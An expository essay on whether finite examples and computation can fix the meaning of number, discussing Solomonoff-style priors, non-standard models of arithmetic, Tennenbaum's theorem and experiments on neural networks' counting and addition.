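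A single example, 68 + 57 = 125, refutes the rule with threshold 57. Nobody could ever write down a sum that refutes the rule in the third row. Every sum that a person or a computer will ever check has both numbers below that rule's threshold, so the rule and addition predict it equally well. By Bayes's theorem, the odds therefore stay at their starting value of 2²⁴⁸ to 1 in favour of addition, however many sums the learner sees.

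Those odds are about 10⁷⁴ to 1. Including all the possible thresholds in rules of this form doesn't change them much, because longer descriptions have much smaller weights. So a learner with this prior has no practical difficulty preferring plus to quus from finitely many examples, without the endless stream that a learner in Gold's model may need.

But the learner's confidence about very large numbers comes entirely from its prior. If the teacher were following the rule with the distant threshold, the learner would be just as sure that the rule was addition, and it would be wrong. Piantadosi and colleagues' argument about very large circles has the same limit. It shows only which rule such a learner will adopt, and D.S. shows that real children sometimes adopt a different one.

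### Simple in which language?

The calculation relied on Python, in which `+` means addition without limit. On most computers today, the basic machine-code instruction for addition works on 64-bit numbers and starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. Addition without limit takes a longer program that splits large numbers into pieces and carries between them. So if we measure simplicity in machine code, the circular rule is simpler than ordinary addition.

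Here examples can correct the learner, since sums of 25-digit numbers are easy to write down. Neth describes a general result of this kind, which defenders of the Solomonoff prior often cite. In any two programming languages, the shortest programs for the same sequence differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can translate programs written in the other. So learners who start from different languages almost certainly come to agree as they see more examples, in the sense that the greatest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks towards zero.

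This agreement comes only in the limit. A language could have a built-in symbol, say ⊞, for the rule with the threshold of 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. In this language, x ⊞ y is a very short program, and a program for addition has to be longer because it must do something else for numbers above the threshold. A learner that measured simplicity by program length in this language would prefer ⊞ to addition. It would come to agree with the Python learner only after seeing examples above the threshold, which nobody can produce.

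Neth points out that a real machine would have to approximate the Solomonoff prior, because no program can compute it exactly. But computable approximations don't always come to agree, even in the limit. Neth therefore argues that defenders can appeal to eventual agreement or to computable approximations, but not to both.

An engineer can still choose a language in which addition is short, and it would be perverse to choose one with ⊞ built in. But the engineer recognises the perverse language by already knowing what addition is, so the choice of language passes on that knowledge, as a choice of axioms would. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding assumption in their model. They left out a basic operation for counting in circles because they saw no reason to think young children have one, and they accept that evidence of such an ability would substantially change the model's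 predictions.

### The simplest structure

A participant in the 2012 online discussion about how a computer could understand the integers proposed that a preference for simplicity excludes non-standard numbers as well as strange rules for addition. On this view, people's idea of number is something like "the least fixed point" of zero and successor. A sensible learner would put most of its confidence in this structure because it is the simplest, and non-standard numbers would take extra bits to specify.

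Suppose we form a new collection from 0 and the successors of everything in a collection X. If the new collection is the same as X, then X is a fixed point. The standard numbers form a fixed point, since every standard number is either 0 or the successor of another. The standard numbers together with a chain that runs forever in both directions also form a fixed point, because each element of the chain is the successor of the one before it. The *least* fixed point is the one contained in all the others, so it doesn't include the chain.

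*Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics* (Cousot, 2026) gives this definition of the natural numbers and shows that it is equivalent to second-order induction. The definition is good for someone who already understands "all collections", but it has the same weakness as second-order induction, because the least fixed point in a Henkin model can include non-standard numbers.

The preference for simple rules is meant to supplement the definition. It helps somewhat when each structure needs its own description. A program that lists the ordinary numbers needs another line to include ∞, the extra object that is its own successor. The non-standard model of addition made of pairs needs a routine for handling fractions. No program can carry out the addition and multiplication of non-standard models of full PA, as a later section explains. A learner that preferred the simplest description would choose the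 standard numbers.

Someone can mean a non-standard structure without having a separate description of it. Suppose the learner's description is "0 is a number, the successor of a number is a number, and nothing else is". A sceptic can interpret this sentence in a non-standard model. The sentence is the same length either way, so a prior that depends on length gives no reason to prefer one interpretation, and examples can't distinguish the two.

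The measure of simplicity also relies on the notion it is supposed to secure, since a program is a finite string of bits whose length is a standard number. Piantadosi and colleagues similarly notice that the language in their own model can produce "next", "next of next", "next of next of next" and so on without end, and that this series of expressions already has the structure of the natural numbers. They reply that the learner doesn't use the expressions *as* numbers, which is a fair answer to the charge of circularity. But anyone who says that the series contains all the finite expressions and no others is relying on the ordinary meaning of "finite".

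### One text, two readings

Perhaps a program is less open to interpretation than a sentence. Cousot shows that the rules for reasoning about programs leave room for non-standard interpretations too. His example is a loop that keeps adding 1 to x forever. If x starts at 0, its successive values are

0, 1, 2, 3, …

Computer scientists often prove facts about loops with a system of rules known as Hoare logic. To prove that something is true throughout a loop, they show that it is true at the start and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. Cousot finds that these rules also allow a run in which the values of x are

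0, 1, 2, 3, …  …, −2′, −1′, 0′, 1′, 2′, …

where the marked values are non-standard and come after all the ordinary ones. Every step within each part is a correct pass through the loop, and nothing in the rules connects the two parts. Cousot passes on an example from a reviewer in which a second variable, y, is 0 at the start and no instruction ever changes it. In the non-standard part of the run, y can still have another value, because no step leads from the ordinary part to the non-standard part.

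Cousot proposes to exclude such runs with extra requirements, based on methods for proving that programs stop. Ordinary runs always meet these requirements, so existing proofs remain valid. This helps someone who wants to define a programming language precisely. But the usual way to prove that a program stops is to find a quantity that decreases at every step and can't decrease forever, and you can subtract 1 from a non-standard number *a* forever, giving *a* − 1, *a* − 2 and so on. The method therefore excludes non-standard runs only if "forever" already has its ordinary meaning. Cousot also allows statements about a program to pick out any set of states, which again assumes that "all collections" already has its ordinary meaning.

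The counting program that Piantadosi and colleagues' learner finds also has two readings. In a non-standard model, we can apply it to a set with *a* members, where *a* is non-standard. It removes a member, finds the word for the remaining *a* − 1, and outputs the next word. In the model, this takes *a* steps and ends with the *a*th word in the list. No child will ever be given a set with *a* members to count, but the program would be the same length if one could be.

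## Do trained neural networks learn to count and add without limit?

Unlike the learners in the previous section, which compared short programs, a neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little until the network's answers match the examples. Any preference for simple rules comes from the network's design and training, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it continues a pattern.

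Counting and addition suit such experiments because the right answer is clear however long the input is. Researchers usually measure length generalisation, which is a network's success on inputs longer than any it was trained on.

### Sums with a few more digits

Barman and colleagues tested this alongside their argument about Kripke's sceptic. They used six publicly available language models, from GPT-2 small (released in 2019) to Lucie-7B (about 7 billion adjustable parameters). All six are transformers, the design behind most current language models.

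The researchers trained each model on 50,000 sums in ordinary text. The numbers had at most 6 digits for the three smallest models, 15 for Llama-3.2-1B, 20 for Qwen3-0.6B and 30 for Lucie-7B. They then tested each model on new sums of the same lengths, on sums with one or two more digits, and on sums with three or four more. An answer counted as right only if every digit was right.

Lucie-7B got 98.6 per cent of the sums right when the numbers had up to 30 digits, 13.6 per cent when they had 31 or 32, and 2.3 per cent when they had 33 or 34. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 94.4 per cent to 0.1 per cent with one or two extra digits. GPT-2 small's accuracy fell from 30 per cent to zero, but it had hardly learned the short sums, so its failure on longer ones is unsurprising.

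Occasional slips can't explain a drop like Llama's. Someone who adds on paper and gets 94 per cent of 15-digit sums right should do only slightly worse at 17 digits, since there are only two more columns where they could slip. What Llama learned therefore depended on the length of the numbers.

However, the network may be struggling with longer numerals rather than with addition itself. Barman and colleagues point out that longer sums involve both, and their results don't fully separate the two. Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and the breaks in a long number may not line up with its columns, so a network might fail because it loses track of which digits belong together.

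### Six kinds of help

Barman and colleagues then tried six ways of building in more structure, three of them for addition.

- **Columns.** For the three smallest models, they replaced each number with a special token and supplied its digits separately, starting from the units, so that 372 became (2, 7, 3). A new component produced the answer in the same order.
- **An extra signal.** The larger models kept ordinary text, but each number also came with a code for its value. During training, the models had additional exercises on features such as carries and the length of the answer.
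- **Column labels.** For Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers also tried a scheme modelled on one called Abacus, which labels each digit with its column but gives no instructions for carrying.

The table gives the percentage of sums that each model got right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Method | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | plain text | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
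| | | columns | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | plain text | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | | columns | 100.0 | 59.0 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | plain text | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| | | columns | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | plain text | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | | extra signal | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | plain text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | | extra signal | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
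| | | column labels | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | plain text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| | | extra signal | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

With help, every model did much better on sums with one or two extra digits. The column labels helped most on the longest sums, raising Qwen3-0.6B's score from zero to 34 per cent. The labels contain nothing about carrying, so this suggests that much of the original failure came from not lining up the digits.

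The researchers also used a simple formula to read the last digit of a sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal numbers. The formula was right 12.7 per cent of the time after the model was trained on plain text, barely better than guessing, and 84.8 per cent of the time after it was trained with the extra signal. Even with the extra signal, the model solved almost none of the longest sums. But the formula was tested only on numbers below 1,000, so the result doesn't show that the model had the last digit of a long sum available and failed to use it.

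The other three kinds of help concerned an easier task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. The researchers told a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to assume that the answer is yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first negative number. The model did better on short and medium sequences but still failed on long ones. The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers. Some learned to write the running answer after each number, and some used a different formula for how strongly each token draws on the others. Writing the running answer let the networks handle longer sequences, but their accuracy eventually collapsed.

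### Following a written rule

In another test, Barman and colleagues put a complete rule for addition into the prompt, the text that a model receives. The recursive rule adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes down one digit, removes the last digits and repeats with what is left. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 9, 1 and the carry, writes 1 and carries 1, which makes 112. The model had to record every step and then give the sum.

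Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell gradually, from 90 per cent on 5-digit sums to 39 per cent on 35-digit sums, unlike the sudden drops in the first experiment. If the model had a 90 per cent chance of getting each stretch of five digits right, it would get 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the 35-digit sums right, so a steady error rate could explain most of its decline. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero over the same lengths, but the same calculation predicts 25 per cent.

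Qwen3-32B answered 90 of the 5-digit sums correctly, but it recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those. Over all lengths, it removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of steps. It got the carry right only about half the time, which is no better than writing the same carry at every step. It got the new digit right only 14.2 per cent of the time. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote only zeros as the digits of the result, and its last recorded step would give 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

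So the model must have found the sum without using the steps it wrote down. Someone who marked only the answers would have concluded that it followed the rule. The prompt still helped. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 26 per cent right when asked for the sum directly, and 14 per cent when asked to work step by step without the rule.

Models also gave right answers with faulty working in geometry. Barman and colleagues gave models a criterion, such as a test for whether three points lie on one line, and asked yes-or-no questions about particular points. OLMo-2-32B gave the right answer 57.4 per cent of the time, but only 17.6 per cent of its responses combined a right answer with sound working.

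None of these models is among the strongest systems of 2026. The researchers also turned off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and supplied no calculator. The failures therefore don't show where more capable systems would fail.

### From a story to a formula

Barman and colleagues think that a learner needs recursion and abstraction to get from finitely many examples to a general rule. Abstraction replaces particular numbers with variables. In one of their problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A model must turn this into the formula (a − b − c)d, and then apply its formula to a laboratory that produces 347 ceramic blanks, sets some aside and sells the others.

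The test had 214 such pairs. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B both solved about 90 per cent of the second problems directly. But when they had to write a formula for the first problem and apply it to the second, Qwen3-32B got 86.9 per cent right and Qwen3-8B got 72.0 per cent.

The researchers then replaced the quantities with much larger ones, up to 13 digits long. Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5 per cent, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent. The models still wrote the formulas about as well as before, since the first problem in each pair had not changed.

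Barman and colleagues take this to show that a model can form an abstraction without being able to apply it reliably. In one of their own checks, however, Qwen3-32B scored almost the same, 45.3 per cent, when it received the large quantities with their labels and solved the problems directly, without first writing a formula. So most of the drop in score probably came from calculating with long numbers, which was also the obstacle in the test of addition.

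### Counting past fifty

In an earlier experiment with an even simpler task, Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained small networks to read a row of identical letters and give the count at each one (1, 2, 3 and so on). The training rows had 50 letters, and the test rows had up to 100. The researchers wanted to know whether a network would keep adding one beyond the counts it had practised, as children eventually do.

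In the simplest version of the task, the best transformers got every count up to 50 right and every count above 50 wrong. The failure was almost unavoidable, because they had never been trained to produce the word "51". Chang and Bisk therefore added practice in reciting the numbers up to 100. The networks learned to recite perfectly but still got every count above 50 wrong.

The researchers then tried two other ways to teach the larger number words. In the first, the networks practised counting one letter up to 100 and another only up to 50. Most could then count the second letter past 50, with the best scores between 69 and 100 per cent. But this doesn't test the step to "one more", because the networks had already counted to 100 with the first letter.

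The second way was harder. Each row started with a number, and the network had to continue counting from there. A row that started with 45 could reach "95" with only 50 letters, so the network learned all the words up to 100 without seeing more than 50 letters in any row.

The results depended on how the transformer represented the order of its tokens. A transformer processes all its tokens at once, so designers usually add a code for each token's position. Chang and Bisk compared four such codes and a transformer with none. In this harder version of the task, a four-layer network with a code called rotary encoting got 98.9 per cent of the larger counts right, while the best scores for the others ranged from 46 to 84 per cent. Results also varied greatly by chance between training runs. These figures come from the best of five runs, and the code that reached 84 per cent scored only 31 per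 cent in its median run.

Tests on longer rows showed that even the rotary network had not learned to count in general. When Chang and Bisk trained it on rows of up to 50 letters and tested it on rows of up to 200, it got only 22 per cent of the larger counts right. When they trained it on rows of up to 25 and again tested it on rows of up to 200, it got 11 per cent right.

Older recurrent networks did much better. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, so it repeats the same operation at every letter, which is close to adding one. With a single layer, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM (long short-term memory) both scored 100 per cent in the harder version. Among newer recurrent designs, Mamba scored 8 per cent and RWKV-v6 29 per cent with one layer, though both did better with more layers. Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer designs lose the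 ability to count because they restrict how the state is updated, which makes them faster to train.

The older networks can't count forever, even if they score perfectly on rows of up to 100 letters, because a computer stores a network's state with limited precision. If the state consists of 1,024 numbers, the largest size that Chang and Bisk tried, and each number takes 32 bits, there are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible states, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. A network that reads the same letter again and again must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Its counting is therefore circular, like the list of number words that Jan learned, though the circle could be too long for anyone to notice.

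### Adding on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined the numbers inside three language models to find out what they compute when they add. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1-8B got 98 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent.

They found that the models represent a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities:

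*a*, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first is a position on a line. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock that returns to its starting point after T steps. On the circle with T = 10, for example, 8, 68 and 128 are in the same place. Combining the line with the circles makes a kind of spiral, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

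On their account, the models add by turning these clocks. For 68 + 57, the clock with T = 10 starts at 8 and moves 7 steps to 5, the last digit of 125. The clock with T = 100 moves from 68 to 25. The clocks with T = 2 and T = 5 show that the answer is odd and divisible by 5.

To check that GPT-J uses this code, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its internal representation of that number with the nine-part description of the right one, and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer. Substituting the full representation of the right number had an effect of 8.34 on their scale, and the nine-part description alone had an effect of 7.21. A description of the same kind using powers of *a* instead of circles had an effect of only 3.09.

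In GPT-J, a few components in the middle layers bring together the codes for the two numbers. Later layers combine them into a code for the sum, and the last layers turn that code into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact calculation that combines the codes, but they suggest it uses trigonometric identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

### A general rule or a bounded approximation?

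Part of this mechanism is general, because turning the clock with T = 10 gives the right last digit for numbers of any size. But all four clocks return to their starting positions after 100 steps, so only the line can distinguish 25 from 125. Kantamneni and Tegmark have preliminary evidence that GPT-J's line is too noisy to give accurate sums by itself. A rough idea of size is enough to choose between 25 and 125, but choosing between 1,000,025 and 1,000,125 would take much greater precision, and the precision needed grows without limit as the numbers get longer. The mechanism as described therefore has exact parts, but as a whole it only approximates addition over a limited range.

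Models must do something else with longer numbers. GPT-J already represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the clocks may be only one of several methods a model combines. They cite Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules instead of one definite procedure.

Some of the counting networks seem to have taken a shortcut too. In one of Chang and Bisk's tasks, the count starts again after every ten letters. They think the successful transformers find the first letter, subtract its position code from the current letter's, and keep the last digit of the difference. Such a network gets the count from position codes instead of adding one at each letter, and it has only as many codes as its designers supplied.

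*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) gives another sign that networks don't add as people do on paper. The researchers trained transformers to add four numbers, as in 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 = 2,219, and tracked the errors in each digit of the answer. People work from the units to the thousands, but the networks learned the digits in roughly the reverse order. The pattern persisted in a network ten times larger and in one that had been trained on ordinary text first. Training on examples that spelled out the hundreds, tens and units changed how learning progressed, but it still didn't follow the method people use on paper.

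### How many wrong functions fit the examples

Networks generalise very well within the lengths they were trained on, although they fail on longer inputs. In addition of two numbers from 0 to 9,999, there are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. The number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is therefore 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits.

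A training set of 992 sums fixes the answers to those sums and leaves the other 99,999,008 open. The number of functions that fit every example has more than 430 million digits. If we picked one of these functions at random, we would expect it to get about one in 20,000 of the remaining sums right. The chance that it would get at least half of them right is about 1 in 10¹⁸⁵˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰.

Transformers do far better at addition than a learner with no preference among the functions that fit its training examples. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained more than a thousand transformers on four-digit addition at each of several training-set sizes. Performance began to improve much more steeply at around 415 examples. A learner with no preference would learn nothing about new sums from 415 examples, or even from 99 million, because every answer to a new sum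 would remain equally likely.

Unlike the learners in Barman and colleagues' formal result, trained networks therefore don't treat all new cases alike. But favoring functions that are right on four-digit sums doesn't amount to favoring addition. The networks that failed on longer sums seem to have learned functions that agree with addition only up to a certain length.

### What a calculator changes

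Barman and colleagues acknowledge that tools could let models add much longer numbers. For example, a language model that can run Python can use it to add whole numbers of any length that the computer's memory can hold. The model must still copy the digits into the program and the answer back out without mistakes, which may also get harder as the numbers get longer.

This is a good solution for someone who only needs correct sums. But the rule for carrying then comes from Python's code, which programmers wrote, so a high score no longer shows that the network learned the rule from examples. Testers have to remove the calculator to find out what training achieved, though they should leave it in when testing the whole system.

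### Right at every length

The errors in all these experiments are finite deviations. Testing can find them one at a time but can never rule them all out.

Engineers might avoid this problem by proving that a network, given enough memory, would add any two numbers correctly. They could use induction on the number of digits, showing that the network is right for one-digit numbers and that, if it is right for numbers of any given length, it is right for numbers one digit longer. Such a proof would rule out errors at every finite length, including lengths that no test could reach.

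But if the proof used only the axioms of PA, its conclusion would be true in every model of PA. In a non-standard model, "any two numbers" includes numbers with a non-standard number of digits, so the theorem implies that the network's method adds those correctly too. The proof would therefore hold whether the network's numerals stood for only the standard numbers or for the elements of a non-standard model.

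## Does the ability to compute rule out non-standard numbers?

A proof that a network adds correctly at every length also holds for non-standard numbers, but nobody could run the network on two of them. Perhaps a machine's numbers are the things it can calculate with, which would exclude non-standard numbers. The main support for this idea is a theorem that the logician Stanley Tennenbaum announced in 1959.

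### What the theorem states

Programs work on symbols, so we have to label a model's elements before we can ask whether a program could add them. If the model is countable, ordinary numbers can serve as labels. The Open Logic Project's *computable models*, part of a free logic textbook, does this for the ordinary numbers plus ∞, the extra object that is its own successor. The label 0 stands for ∞, and the label n + 1 stands for the number n. To add the elements labelled x and y, a program returns x + y − 1 if neither label is 0, and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3, it receives the labels 3 and 4 and returns 6, which is the label of 5. A similar formula gives products, so a program can do all the arithmetic of this structure, including sums that involve ∞.

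A model is computable if we can label its elements so that programs can add and multiply them. According to Tennenbaum's theorem, the standard numbers are the only computable model of PA. In a countable non-standard model of PA, no program can compute either addition or multiplication, whatever labels we choose. An uncountable model isn't computable because it has more elements than there are labels. The structure with ∞ is not a counterexample, because induction fails in it and so it is not a model of PA.

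Programs can still compute some relations in non-standard models of PA. Peter Smith's lecture notes, *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, mention models in which a program can tell which of two elements is larger. Schmerl (1998), in *Recursive Models and the Divisibility Poset*, found a model in which a program can tell whether one element divides another.

### Why no program can add

The following proof is a slightly simplified version of Smith's.

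1. **Two sets that no program can separate.** Number all the programs, and run each one with its own number as input. Let A be the set of programs that stop and output 0, and B the set of programs that stop and output 1. Suppose some program separated them, by always stopping with the output 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. Now run this program on its own number. If it outputs 1, it is in B, so it should have output 0. If it outputs 0, it is in A, so it should have output 1. No such program can exist.

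2. **A set in the model that separates them.** Choose a non-standard number *e*. Let X be the set of ordinary numbers n for which, in the model, some number below *e* codes a complete run of program n on its own number that ends with the output 0. Every member of A is in X, because its real run has an ordinary code, and every ordinary number is below *e*. No member of B is in X, because PA proves that a program can't end the same run with two different outputs. So X separates A from B, and no program can compute X.

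3. **One number that stores the set.** A number can store a set in its prime divisors. If we number the primes from 0, then 2 · 5 · 7 = 70 stores the set {0, 2, 3}. An ordinary number has finitely many prime divisors, so it can store only a finite set. But PA proves that, for any limit, some number stores exactly the numbers below that limit that have a given property. If the limit is non-standard, it is above all the ordinary numbers. So some element *c* of the model is divisible by the nth prime for exactly those ordinary n that are in X.

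4. **Reading the set by adding.** Suppose a program could add the model's elements. To find out whether 2 is in X, we need to know whether 5 divides *c*. Go through the elements one at a time. For each element y, compute y + y + y + y + y, then add 1 up to four times, and check whether any of the five results is *c*. PA proves that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 when divided by 5, so the search must end. If we reached *c* without adding any 1s, then 5 divides *c*, and 2 is in X. The same method works for every n, so a program could compute X, which contradicts step 2.

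For multiplication, we can run the same search on 2 to the power *c*, multiplying where we added before.

The proof uses only a small part of PA's induction. Kaye's *Tennenbaum's Theorem* notes that the proof works if we allow induction only for formulas in which every "all" or "some" has an upper limit, as in "some number below x".

In *Remedial mathematics?* (2011), a mailing-list post, the logician Dana Scott pairs Tennenbaum's theorem with one by Solomon Feferman, which shows that no formulas of arithmetic can define a non-standard model of true arithmetic. For these models, Feferman's result is stronger than Tennenbaum's, because formulas can define many operations that no program can compute. These are also the models that would be hardest to detect in a machine.

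### Adding is not enough

A system could add without having the standard numbers in mind. The non-standard model of arithmetic with addition alone, whose elements are pairs, has an addition that we can write down explicitly. *Interpretations of Linear Orderings in Presburger Arithmetic* (2019) contrasts such models with non-standard models of PA on this point.

Each element (q, n) pairs a fraction with a whole number. To compare two pairs, compare the fractions, and use the whole numbers only to break a tie. So (0, 1,000,000) is smaller than (½, −40), which is smaller than (½, 3). We add the parts separately:

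(½, 3) + (¾, −5) = (5/4, −2).

We can also divide with a remainder. To divide by 3, divide the fraction exactly and the whole number with a remainder:

(5/4, −2) = (5/12, −1) + (5/12, −1) + (5/12, −1) + (0, 1).

A few lines of code could do all this. The pairs also satisfy every true sentence about addition, including the induction axioms for formulas that use only addition. So they would fit everything a machine did if it added perfectly and reasoned perfectly about addition.

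Tennenbaum's proof doesn't apply to the pairs because no pair stores a set like X. The search in step 4 works, but 5 divides (q, n) exactly when 5 divides n, since we can divide any fraction by 5. If n is not 0, only finitely many primes divide the pair, and if n is 0, all of them do. In both cases, a program can compute the set of primes that divide the pair.

Other non-standard models of addition contain harder sets. *Measuring the Complexity of Countable Presburger Models* (2026) describes how to extend a model with an infinite element that has any consistent list of remainders, one for division by each ordinary number. If no program can compute the list, no program can perform addition in the enlarged model, because running the search in step 4 with such a program would produce the list.

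We can't turn the pairs into a model of PA by defining multiplication on them. The pair (1, 0) is larger than every ordinary number k, so its square would have to be larger than the sum of k copies of it, which is (k, 0). But any pair we choose as the square has a first part smaller than some ordinary k, so that pair is smaller than (k, 0).

Without induction, the ability to multiply as well would still not rule out non-standard numbers, as the structure with ∞ shows. Even with some induction, it may not. In the early 1960s, John Shepherdson built computable non-standard models with addition and multiplication that satisfy induction for formulas without "all" or "some". Familiar theorems can fail in such models. For example, x³ + y³ = z³ can have solutions among the positive numbers.

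### Numbers as things we calculate with

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965 that any objects can serve as the numbers if they come in the right order and we can compute which of two comes first. He later dropped the requirement about computing. In *Computational Structuralism*, Halbach and Horsten (2005) propose keeping a requirement about computing and dropping the one about order. They argue that requiring the elements to come in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on assumes we already know what the numbers are. But people calculate with numbers from the start, and "if we cannot calculate with objects, then they are not numbers". If we therefore require that addition and multiplication be computable and that the axioms of PA hold, Tennenbaum's theorem leaves only the standard numbers.

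To check whether a model meets the requirement, we have to know that every element has a label. But if we could recognise that, we could simply have required every element to have an ordinary numeral. Halbach and Horsten's final proposal therefore treats the numbers themselves as symbols. The intended models are systems of notation, such as Arabic or Roman numerals, that satisfy Peano's axioms and have computable operations. No element can lack a label, because the elements are themselves labels. The Romans still did the same arithmetic as we do, because their numerals and ours have the same structure.

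Quinon and Zdanowski, in *The Intended Model of Arithmetic*, reach a similar view from assumptions about the mind. They assume that people can compute only what a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, can compute, and that the numbers people have in mind obey first-order induction. They then derive the familiar order of the numbers instead of assuming it.

Horsten gave a revised account in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen* ("From Counting to the Numbers", 2012). In his view, the principles of arithmetic that people accept and the method they use for adding jointly settle what their number words refer to. A child who learns to add only needs to use the method, and doesn't need to know that it always works or even to have the idea of a method.

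Horsten chooses adding, although children learn to count first, because a child who can count as far as you like might still apply the word "number" to things that counting never reaches. The teacher could say "and those are all the numbers there are", but Horsten thinks the child would need the concept of a standard number to understand this fully. He argues that adding is different because the teacher presents it as a way to find the sum of *any* two numbers. If the method didn't work for some numbers, the child would not have mastered addition.

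It isn't clear that this makes a difference. The words "any two numbers" seem just as open to interpretation as "all the numbers there are". If the child's word "number" covered extra elements, there would be numbers that the child's method couldn't add, but the child would never meet one and so would never notice.

Horsten's account also implies that people's number words probably didn't single out one structure until they began using induction, at least implicitly, which was long after they could add. Horsten accepts this surprising consequence.

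### Why addition?

PA takes zero, successor, addition and multiplication as basic, but we could instead define them from other basic notions. In *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) constructs a theory with one basic relation, S(x, y, z), from which we can define all the notions of PA. We can also define S in PA, and with these definitions in place, the two theories have the same theorems. But unlike PA, Pakhomov's theory has a computable non-standard model, in which a program can tell whether S holds of any three elements.

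This doesn't contradict Tennenbaum's theorem, because we can define addition from S without being able to compute it from S. Pakhomov defines arithmetic from S through a theory of finite sets. In his definition, x is a member of y if S(x, y, z) holds for every z. A program can check S for one z at a time, but it would have to check infinitely many values of z to confirm that x is a member of y.

*Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem* (2026) develops this method for PA together with all true sentences up to a given level of complexity. But the method can't work for true arithmetic, because Pakhomov proved that no theory equivalent to true arithmetic in this sense has a computable non-standard model.

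Halbach and Horsten can fairly answer that people calculate sums but don't calculate with S. But then we can infer that a machine means the standard numbers only if it can compute addition. It isn't enough that the machine computes *something* and accepts a theory equivalent to PA.

### How many steps are finitely many?

A program computes addition if, for any two numbers, it produces the sum after finitely many steps. In *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2012), Button and Smith object that this assumes what the argument was meant to explain. They imagine a sceptic called Thoralf, who doubts that people can single out the standard numbers because PA has many non-standard models. To show why Tennenbaum's theorem shouldn't persuade him, they compare it with a much easier theorem: if every element of a model of PA has only finitely many elements below it, the model is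 standard. Thoralf would immediately ask what "finitely many" means, and he can ask the same about "computable".

In a non-standard model, adding two numerals on paper, column by column, takes roughly *e* steps if each has *e* digits, where *e* is non-standard. PA proves that this method always stops, so it stops in the model. Anyone who took "finitely many" to include *e* would therefore say that the model's addition is computable. They could also accept Tennenbaum's theorem, and would take it to show that the model is standard.

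In a 2002 talk, Walter Dean tried to strengthen the argument by considering programs that run in polynomial time. Such a program takes at most c · nᵏ steps on an input of size n, for some fixed c and k. Button and Smith answer that c, n and k must then be standard numbers, so the same difficulty arises. Dean later turned against arguments of this kind. In *Models and Computability* (2014), he concludes that Tennenbaum's theorem has the opposite of the hoped-for effect, because it suggests that the meaning of some of our words about computation depends on which model we have in mind.

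We could try to avoid the word "computable". *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) works in a system of logic in which we can treat every function as computable, so the theorem doesn't have to mention computability. But this system also consists of written rules, and Thoralf can ask what gives "function" its intended meaning there.

### Using a method without describing it

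Halbach and Horsten foresaw part of this objection. They distinguish the mathematical definition of computability, which relies on numbers, from the practical notion of following a procedure. People follow procedures for many tasks that don't involve numbers, such as identifying a mushroom. Likewise, someone can add numerals without having a theory of computation.

Button and Smith reply that people's actual practice covers only fairly small numbers. To include the rest, we have to talk about what people could do "in principle", meaning with enough time for any finite number of steps. They think we might as well say that the numbers are whatever we could write as a row of strokes, given enough time. That also gives the right answer, but it too relies on the ordinary meaning of "finite".

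This isn't Kripke's problem about quus, because Thoralf can grant that people would get every ordinary sum right.

Massimiliano Carrara, Matteo Plebani and Enrico Martino make a related objection in a chapter of Boccuni and Sereni's *Objectivity, Realism, and Proof* (2016). They argue that both parts of Horsten's account depend on a grasp of finiteness. The formulas of PA are finite strings of symbols, and so are the numerals that people add. If practice with particular strings is enough to teach someone the general idea of a finite string, counting would already teach it, and addition is unnecessary. They conclude that people have a basic intuition of finiteness that no axioms can capture.

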